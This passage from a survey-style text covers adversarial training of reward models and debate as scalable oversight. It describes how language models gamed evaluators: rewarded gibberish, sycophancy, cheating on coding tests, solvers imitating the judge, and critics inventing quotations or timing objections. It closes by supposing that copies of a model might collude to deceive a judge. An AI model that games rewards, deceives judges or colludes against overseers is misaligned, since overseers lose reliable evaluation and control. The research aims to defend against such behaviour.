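Bukharin and colleagues built their method, Adv-RM, on this finding. A language model acts as the adversary and learns by reinforcement learning to write answers that one reward model, the target, scores highly and a second reward model scores very low. If the target's score $R_1$ is above its average for ordinary answers to the same prompt, the adversary earns

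$$R_1 - \lambda R_2$$

where $R_2$ is the second model's score and $\lambda$ is around 10. An answer below that average always earns less. The adversary therefore looks only for the target's optimistic errors. It learns from both models' scores but never sees a human judgement.

Suppose both models give ordinary answers an average score of 0, and $\lambda$ is 10. If the target model gives a page of gibberish 1.5 and the second model gives it −2, the adversary's reward is 21.5. If both models give an answer 1.5, the reward is −13.5, whether the answer is good or bad. Training therefore steers the adversary away from the errors the two models share. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that the method can miss bad answers that all the reward models rate highly.

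The developers then keep only the answers that caused unusually strong disagreement. For each one, they take an ordinary answer that the target scored above average on the same prompt and label it as the better of the two, so no person has to judge the pair. They add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original comparisons, train a new reward model from scratch, and attack it again.

The attacks were very effective against three leading reward models. Human judges agreed that the adversary's answers were worse than the lower-scoring answers in 100%, 83% and 79% of cases. Ordinary training pushed too far produced such failures only about 20% of the time, because its answers were often still good apart from minor quirks. One reward model gave high scores to answers that just repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to answers without punctuation.

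Retraining made the reward model harder to exploit. Language models trained against it kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as with a conventional reward model. But in the experiments with simulated human preferences, the best quality they reached was only slightly higher. The process took 672 GPU-hours instead of 224. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the results worse, perhaps because the adversary's answers were too similar.

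A reward model's accuracy on ordinary comparisons may not show whether it has become harder to exploit. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) found that its strongest adversarial training made a reward model fit held-out data worse than one with no such training. But a judge model preferred the answers of language models trained using the adversarially trained reward model, and those language models stayed closer to their original behaviour.

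### An adversary for step-by-step solutions

Wrong steps are easier to identify in mathematics because they can be checked against a correct solution. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, trained a language model to rewrite a correct step from a reference solution so that it is wrong but looks right. The process reward model then judges the rewritten step.

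The adversary gains a point if its rewritten step is wrong but the reward model judges it correct, gets nothing if the reward model detects the error, and loses a point if the step is still correct. The reward model gains a point for each correct judgement and loses one for each mistake. The two take turns training, with five updates each. Half the reward model's examples are correct steps, and the other half come from current and earlier versions of the adversary, which helps it keep detecting the kinds of errors it has seen before.

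A program checks whether the rewritten step is wrong by comparing it with the original. It tests whether the algebra simplifies to the same expression, the numbers agree, and the units are consistent. Nobody has to label the wrong steps, but each training problem needs a correct solution.

The adversary's mistakes became subtler during training. In one problem, a die's faces change after the first roll, and the task is to find the probability that the next roll shows a 2. That probability is 1/3 in one case, which has a 1/3 chance of occurring, and 1/6 in the other, which has a 2/3 chance, so the answer is 2/9. Early on, the adversary miscounted the odd faces. Later it worked out both cases correctly but took their unweighted average, which gives 1/4.

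Juneja and colleagues used the reward model to guide four language models on five sets of mathematics problems. Averaged over the individual results, accuracy was 2.3 percentage points higher than with the best conventionally trained alternative, although the paper's headline figure is 3.4. Accuracy did not improve on MATH500, the set most similar to the training problems, but it rose by about 5 points on OlympiadBench. The reward model therefore seems to have learned something about mistakes in general.

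It also worked well as a reward for reinforcement learning. On JEEBench, a set of entrance-exam problems, a 12-billion-parameter model trained with it scored 58.6%, compared with 51.6% when trained with the conventional alternative and 48.2% when rewarded only for correct final answers.

The reward model still accepted solutions that used a theorem without checking its conditions, such as applying a test for alternating series to a series whose terms do not alternate. Juneja and colleagues suspect that the adversary rarely produced this kind of error. Using a larger adversary helped more than using a larger reward model, which suggests that the reward model's progress depends heavily on how varied and subtle the adversary's mistakes are.

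### New flaws after retraining

Bukharin and colleagues' attack stopped working after two rounds of retraining, but the evaluator may still have had flaws that this attack could not find. Go programs retrained against known attacks still lost to newly trained adversaries.

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to act as a counsellor, using a reward model based on psychologists' preferences. The language model's reward kept rising, but its score on a separate benchmark of mental-health conversations peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.39. The share of its replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%.

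They then retrained the reward model on about 15,000 new comparisons, each between a highly rated reply with no known flaw and a reply with at least one. The original training set had about 30,000 comparisons. The retrained reward model was no harder to exploit, since the benchmark score again rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing. Most of the flaws were different from those found the first time. The reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons was 78.5% before retraining and 78.6% after, so it did not reveal either problem.

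Their own method looks for flaws while the language model is learning. Every five training steps, a separate language model reads 32 recent replies with their scores and describes any bad habit that the reward model seems to reward. A judge model checks all later replies against the growing list, and each match lowers the reward by 0.5 points. With this method, the benchmark score ended at 3.84 instead of 3.39. The model that wrote the penalties also graded the benchmark, so it might have scored replies that avoided them higher, but a judge model from another developer found a similar gap (4.05 against 3.59). The method can only detect a habit after it has appeared in several replies.

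Beigi and colleagues also compared retraining with a defence that stays active during training. One language model, the Hacker, learns to earn high rewards without being caught. A small network, the Auditor, learns to detect its cheating from the reward model's internal activations. The researchers find examples of cheating by looking for Hacker answers that score higher than the answer people preferred but differ from the rejected answer in a different way than the preferred answer does. In the main training, they multiply the reward by $A^\gamma$, where $A$ is the Auditor's estimated probability that an answer is genuine and $\gamma$ here sets how strongly the reward is reduced.

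Among high-scoring answers, the Auditor gave genuine ones an average score of 0.89 and cheating ones 0.21, although the reward model scored both groups almost equally. With $\gamma = 2$, an answer the Auditor scores at 0.89 keeps 79% of its reward, and one it scores at 0.21 keeps 4%. Higher values of $\gamma$ reduced cheating further but also began to suppress good answers. The table shows results for the Llama model.

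| Training | Sycophancy | Average length (tokens) | Cheating on coding tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% |
| One ordinary reward model | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% |
| Reward model retrained with Adv-RM | 47.6% | 198 | 36.4% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% |
| Ordinary reward model with the Auditor | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% |

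Beigi and colleagues attribute the Auditor's advantage to its checking every answer, whereas retraining is a one-time repair that the language model can eventually get around. But the Auditor is also fixed during the main training, so the language model could eventually get around it too. A likelier reason is that the Auditor uses information in the reward model's activations that the final score leaves out. Even with the Auditor, the language model cheated on coding tasks almost five times as often as before reinforcement learning.

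### How these adversaries differ from an opponent in a game

In a game, the opponent's reply produces a new position, which may be easier to judge. An adversary that chooses among reward models doesn't change the answer and only adds a second evaluation of it. The adversary for mathematical steps is more like a real opponent, because the reference solution shows whether it has produced an actual mistake. In Adv-RM, by contrast, a low score from the second reward model is only a sign that the answer may be bad.

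The simulated opponent in a game replies to every line while the program is still choosing a move. Taking the lowest score in an ensemble similarly tests every candidate answer during selection. Retraining happens beforehand, so no opponent challenges the answer that wins. Suppose one answer in 1,000 exploits a flaw in the evaluator, and retraining cuts that to one in 10,000. The chance that a best-of-1,000 sample includes such an answer drops from 63% to about 10%, but it rises back to 63% with 10,000 candidates.

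These adversaries have an advantage over a game program's simulated opponent, which uses the same evaluator as the program. A second reward model can make different mistakes from the first, and an Auditor can use information that the score leaves out. Retraining can also correct an error for all later uses.

An adversary with real moves could give stronger evidence of failure on coding tasks than the Auditor can. Suppose a program passes its visible tests because the expected answers are written into it. The adversary could run it on a new input, and the wrong output would show that the program doesn't work. The Auditor can only estimate from the reward model's activations how likely the program is to be cheating.

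## Debate and trained critics as an opponent in argument

In *debate*, two models argue in front of a judge, either a person or a weaker model, who reads the exchange and picks a winner. The opponent has real moves because each objection gives the judge something new to check. In game-search terms, the judge is the evaluator and the end of the exchange is the leaf. Debate is structured more like a game than adversarial training of reward models is, but it has no rules that settle who has won.

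### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed using debate to train AI systems on questions that are too hard for people to judge directly. Two agents each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The debate is zero-sum. After training, a model can answer questions without debating.

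In their example, two debaters argue about where to go on vacation, with Alice suggesting Alaska and Bob suggesting Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would choose it. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, which refutes Bob's answer. If Bob can reply that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, Bali is ahead again. The judge never has to list every destination or argument, because each debater picks the reply that most weakens the other's case.

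All the possible arguments form a tree, and a debate follows one path through it. Suppose Alice makes a statement $x$, Bob replies with $y$, and $H(q,x,y)$ is 1 if the judge then sides with Alice on question $q$ and 0 otherwise. With perfect play, the result is

$$\max_x \min_y H(q,x,y)$$

so Alice's statements are MAX layers and Bob's are MIN layers. Irving and colleagues compare this to two strong Go programs playing out a position. A novice can't judge the first move but can count the score at the end.

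A judge may be able to reject a large false claim by checking one small part of it. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 prime numbers up to 100, when there are 25. A judge who can't count them might accept this. Under the rules, Alice must say how many lie in each half of the range, and if her total is wrong, at least one half must be wrong too. She says 15 up to 50, which is correct, and 11 from 51 to 100, which is one too many. Bob points to the second half, and Alice splits it again. Bob keeps choosing a half with a wrong count, and after seven splits Alice has to defend a claim about a single number, such as that 51 is prime. The judge sees that 51 is 3 × 17, and Alice loses. For the numbers up to a million, 20 splits would be enough.

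Irving and colleagues proved that a judge who can check only simple steps can settle any problem in the class PSPACE if the debaters play perfectly and have enough rounds. This class includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns. A judge who checks a single agent's answers can settle only problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to verify.

The proposal depends on the claim that in debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." In the prime number example, this holds if Bob knows which half is wrong and the judge is right about 51. Irving and colleagues think the claim should be tested for each kind of task. In their first experiment, two agents took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a weak classifier. The classifier was 88.9% accurate with six pixels chosen this way and 59.4% accurate with random pixels. This comparison did not show whether the opponent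 helped, because a single agent choosing pixels might have done as well.

### Arguing with and without an opponent

*Consultancy* is a better comparison. One model, arguing alone, tries to convince the judge of an answer that is wrong half the time.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) compared the two using questions about science-fiction stories that the arguing models could read and the judge could not. Each question had one correct answer and one tempting wrong answer. The models argued for three rounds, and a tool marked which quotations came from the story. The table shows how often the judge chose the correct answer.

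| Help for the judge | Language model judge | Human judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues then made the models more persuasive, mainly by using best-of-n to pick the arguments that another model rated most convincing. The language model judge became less accurate with more persuasive consultants but more accurate with more persuasive debaters. In debate, the extra persuasiveness helped the side with the correct answer more than its opponent. This is some of the best evidence that optimizing arguments to persuade an evaluator can make its judgments more accurate when an opponent is present.

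Much of this success depended on the quotations. The judge's accuracy fell without them, and it was higher with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together. Khan and colleagues expect that a debater without verified evidence could invent a different story. A verified quotation is a fact that the judge doesn't have to estimate, much like a finished game in a search tree.

Consultancy is also an easy baseline to beat, because language models tend to agree with whoever is addressing them, and a judge that always agreed with the consultant would be right only half the time.

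Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) compared debate with consultancy and with a judge answering alone in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. They used nine sets of questions and four judges, most of them weaker than the debaters. Debate beat consultancy on every set. When only the debaters could see an article containing the answer, debate also beat the judge alone, except with the weakest judge. When everyone had the same information, the benefit mostly disappeared. On text questions of this kind, one judge did significantly better with debate, another showed no clear difference, and the weakest judge and the one as strong as the debaters did worse. Stronger debaters raised accuracy only slightly, and extra rounds had no significant effect.

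In a more realistic version, the model argued for the answer it thought was right, and it was correct on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task. Judges believed a model arguing alone about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. When it faced an opponent, they caught many more of the wrong answers but also rejected more of the correct ones. A MIN layer in a game tree likewise catches more overrated moves but also rejects more good ones.

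In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) went beyond selection and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to win debates about stories that the judge couldn't read. They first retrained the judge because the original had agreed with consultants 72% of the time. Debate training then raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, while training consultants brought no such improvement.

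In another test, called "double consultancy", the judge read one consultant's case for each answer, but neither consultant saw the other's. This closed most of the gap between debate and ordinary consultancy. So the opponent helped mostly by presenting the case for the other answer, and less by refuting the first model's argument. However, the judge's accuracy under double consultancy did not improve as the consultants became more skilled.

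### Minimax against a fixed judge

The experiments on solved games never used the same evaluator to compare search with an opponent and search without one. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2* describes such a comparison for images. The judge was a small network that had learned to classify pictures from 4 of their 36 cells, chosen at random. In consultancy, a program named a class and picked the four cells that made the judge most confident in that class. In debate, an opponent picked two of the four to make the judge less confident. The experiment computed minimax exactly and could weaken the players by making them choose at random among their better options.

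When the consultant's choices were fully optimised rather than random, it named the correct class less often on all six sets of images, by 3.1 to 22.8 percentage points. With an opponent, accuracy under full optimisation was between 4.0 points lower and 1.8 points higher than with random choices. We would expect this difference if an opponent corrects an over-optimistic evaluator.

Debate was never more than 2.9 points better than averaging the judge's opinion over random choices of cells, which requires neither optimisation nor an opponent. The opponent mostly prevented search from doing harm, and even this advantage disappeared when the judge was retrained on the cells that the players chose. On handwritten digits, when the judge could also see the class that the program had named, consultancy reached 94.4% after this retraining and the best form of debate reached 94.1%. Training an evaluator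 on the results of its own search can therefore provide much of the benefit of an opponent, if someone knows the right answers.

The research group Arcadia Alignment, in *debate with self play best of n optimization*, built similar trees from text. For each question, a language model wrote 50 answers and 50 critiques of each answer, and a weaker model judged every pair. If $J(a,c)$ is the judge's score for answer $a$ after reading critique $c$, the ideal choice of answer is

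$$\arg\max_a \min_c J(a,c)$$

The researchers could vary how strongly they selected the answers and the critiques. Selecting answers by the judge's score alone lowered accuracy on programming problems but raised it by about 20 points on a set of visual puzzles. Adding a critique of each answer removed the decline on the programming problems.

However, minimising over critiques, by selecting the most damaging of ten, worked no better, within the margin of error, than using an ordinary one. The critique seems to have helped by giving the judge information. With only 28 questions in the main experiments, Arcadia Alignment could not rule out a small benefit from minimising. The choice of critique might also have mattered more if the answers had been selected more strongly.

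### Training a solver and a critic together

Selection only finds flaws that the model already produces fairly often, whereas training can gradually teach it new ways to exploit the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate during training in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They trained a Gemini model on competition mathematics, with a smaller Gemini model as a fixed judge. In the baseline, a solver received a reward $r$, the fraction of eight judge votes in its favour. In the debate version, a critic with the same weights as the solver replied to each solution and received $1-r$. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

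In the baseline, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. The solver learned to insert comments that imitated the judge or a critic, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by 30% of the way through training. The judge's explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With the critic, the solver did not develop these tricks, and its accuracy stayed near its peak.

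Peak accuracy on new problems was 72.6% without the critic and 74.7% with it, compared with 77.3% when the reward came from the correct answers. The stability after the peak matters more than the 2-point gain, because developers who lack correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

Part of the stability may come from slower learning, because the debate runs used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate and only half of each batch trained the solver. But slower learning alone would not obviously produce a higher peak.

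In preliminary runs, a critic that did not learn alongside the solver did no better than the baseline. Arcadia Alignment had found an ordinary critic sufficient, but its experiments used answers from a fixed model. A solver in training can learn to get past a fixed critic, much as new adversaries got past KataGo's defences.

The critic also helped when the researchers weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. Letting the solver answer the critic helped further, and brought accuracy close to what the stronger judge achieved with a critic alone.

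### Critics that exploit the judge

The critic is rewarded when the judge rejects a solution, whether or not the solution is wrong. It therefore searches for the judge's pessimistic errors, just as the solver searches for the optimistic ones.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues saw this happen when they set no word limit. The critic wrote longer and longer critiques, which the judge favoured, and soon won almost every debate. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle mistake. With the weakened judge, even a limited critic invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem. The researchers had told some critics to confirm correct solutions, but training on the reward overrode the instruction.

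*research update rl on debate games shows proposal accuracy* describes a more extreme case, in which a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model argued before an 8-billion-parameter Llama judge. When the critic spoke last, it learned to call a solution correct at first and then call it wrong in its final statement, after the solver's last chance to reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions, but the solver's accuracy kept rising and ended higher than that of a model trained without a critic.

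A judge that accepts 30% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones makes many mistakes, but it still rewards correct solutions more often. Similarly, in the king-and-rook endgame, a bias that affected all moves equally did little harm to the choice between them. However, the results come from a single random seed, and training would stop improving the solver if the critic could get correct and wrong solutions rejected equally often.

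One possible remedy is to penalise the critic when the solver shows that an objection is false. Another is to have both sides write their final statements at the same time.

A third approach is to let the critic agree, which Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested on programming and logic problems in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. In three of five pairings of models, judges were 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to accept a wrong answer with such a critic than under consultancy, and about as likely to reject a correct one. In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise its objections instead of checking them. The researchers accepted in a discussion of the work, *when does debate help a weak judge*, that this form of debate is not adversarial, so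 a critic can evidently help without trying to win.

How much debate helps also depends on the judge's ability. In one version of an experiment in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), reading a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested a format in which two models work through their disagreement step by step. The weakest judge did 6.3 points better with this format than with debate, while two stronger judges did about 3 to 4 points worse. When the debaters are untrained, an opponent may therefore be less useful to weaker judges, even though they need more help.

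Developers can also train critics to assist people. According to Elasky and colleagues' review of earlier research, model-written critiques have helped people find flaws in summaries and code, but critics sometimes invent problems. Larger models are better critics, but their own outputs are harder to criticise. *Prover-verifier training* instead trains a model to write solutions that a small verifier can evaluate. This is meant to make the reasoning easier to follow, but that doesn't guarantee that the conclusion is true.

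### Flaws that neither side can find

Even a perfectly honest critic may be unable to show where an argument goes wrong. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano called this the problem of *obfuscated arguments*. They raised it after running debates between people, mostly about physics questions that *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) describes as simple but counterintuitive.

In the example with 26 primes, Bob could win because he knew which half contained the mistake. Suppose instead that Alice claims a huge number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. She divides the possible divisors, up to the number's square root, into 100 ranges and claims that none of them contains a divisor. Exactly one of these claims is false. Bob can quickly show with a standard test that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal its factors, and nobody knows a fast way to find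 them. If he has to tell the judge which range to check, he can only guess, with a 1% chance of being right.

Alice may not know where the mistake is either, so questioning her won't reveal it. A judge who rules against Bob whenever he can't find the flaw will accept false conclusions, but one who takes his word that a flaw exists will also reject sound arguments. Bob could show the judge the test in this case, but other arguments may have no such test.

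*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes that Bob estimate the probability that each claim is true, instead of having to find the false one. In the example, he could give each range a 99% chance of containing no divisor. Alice can't profitably dispute any one of these estimates, because she can't tell the false claim from the others. But 100 claims with a 1% chance of error each should contain one error on average, so the judge has reason to doubt the conclusion even though nobody has found the flaw.

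The method relies on *computational indistinguishability*, which means Bob's estimates only have to be good enough that Alice can't feasibly tell them from the truth. In the full version, the debate continues into the disputed claims, and the debaters receive rewards in every round.

The protocol makes debate harder for honest debaters, because a sound argument with 100 uncertain steps can look just as doubtful as Alice's. They need arguments whose conclusions don't depend on such small differences in probability. None of the training experiments described here used this protocol. Their judges read the whole exchange, and the arguments were short enough that a critic could usually point to a particular step.

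### Copies with the same blind spots

The critic is often a copy of the solver, so the two may share mistakes. If both treat the same false theorem as true, the critic is unlikely to object when the solver uses it. KataGo's simulated opponent missed the ring attack for a similar reason.

A critic has some advantages over a simulated opponent in a game. It is given a finished solution and only has to look for mistakes, which may be easier than solving the problem. The judge can also be a different model, with different errors.

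Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tested how much the critic could learn by training it on correct answers while the solver's solutions stayed fixed. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones accurately, so mistakes it shared with the solver did not stop it from recognising errors. But it improved only slowly when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the truth. The researchers suspect that the judge was too hard to persuade or its verdicts too noisy. In that experiment, convincing the judge of a flaw was harder than finding it. The mathematics problems had definite answers, however, and the critic may have more trouble finding the solver's mistakes in subjects where nobody can supply correct answers for training.

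*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) raises the possibility that two copies of an advanced system might also cooperate to deceive the judge. Irving and colleagues point out that because one debater's gain is the other's loss, remembering earlier debates would not change the best way to play. This argument assumes that both models are trying to win. If they share a goal that they value more than winning, the critic could stay silent about a flaw it has found, and the judge would see only an unrefuted solution.
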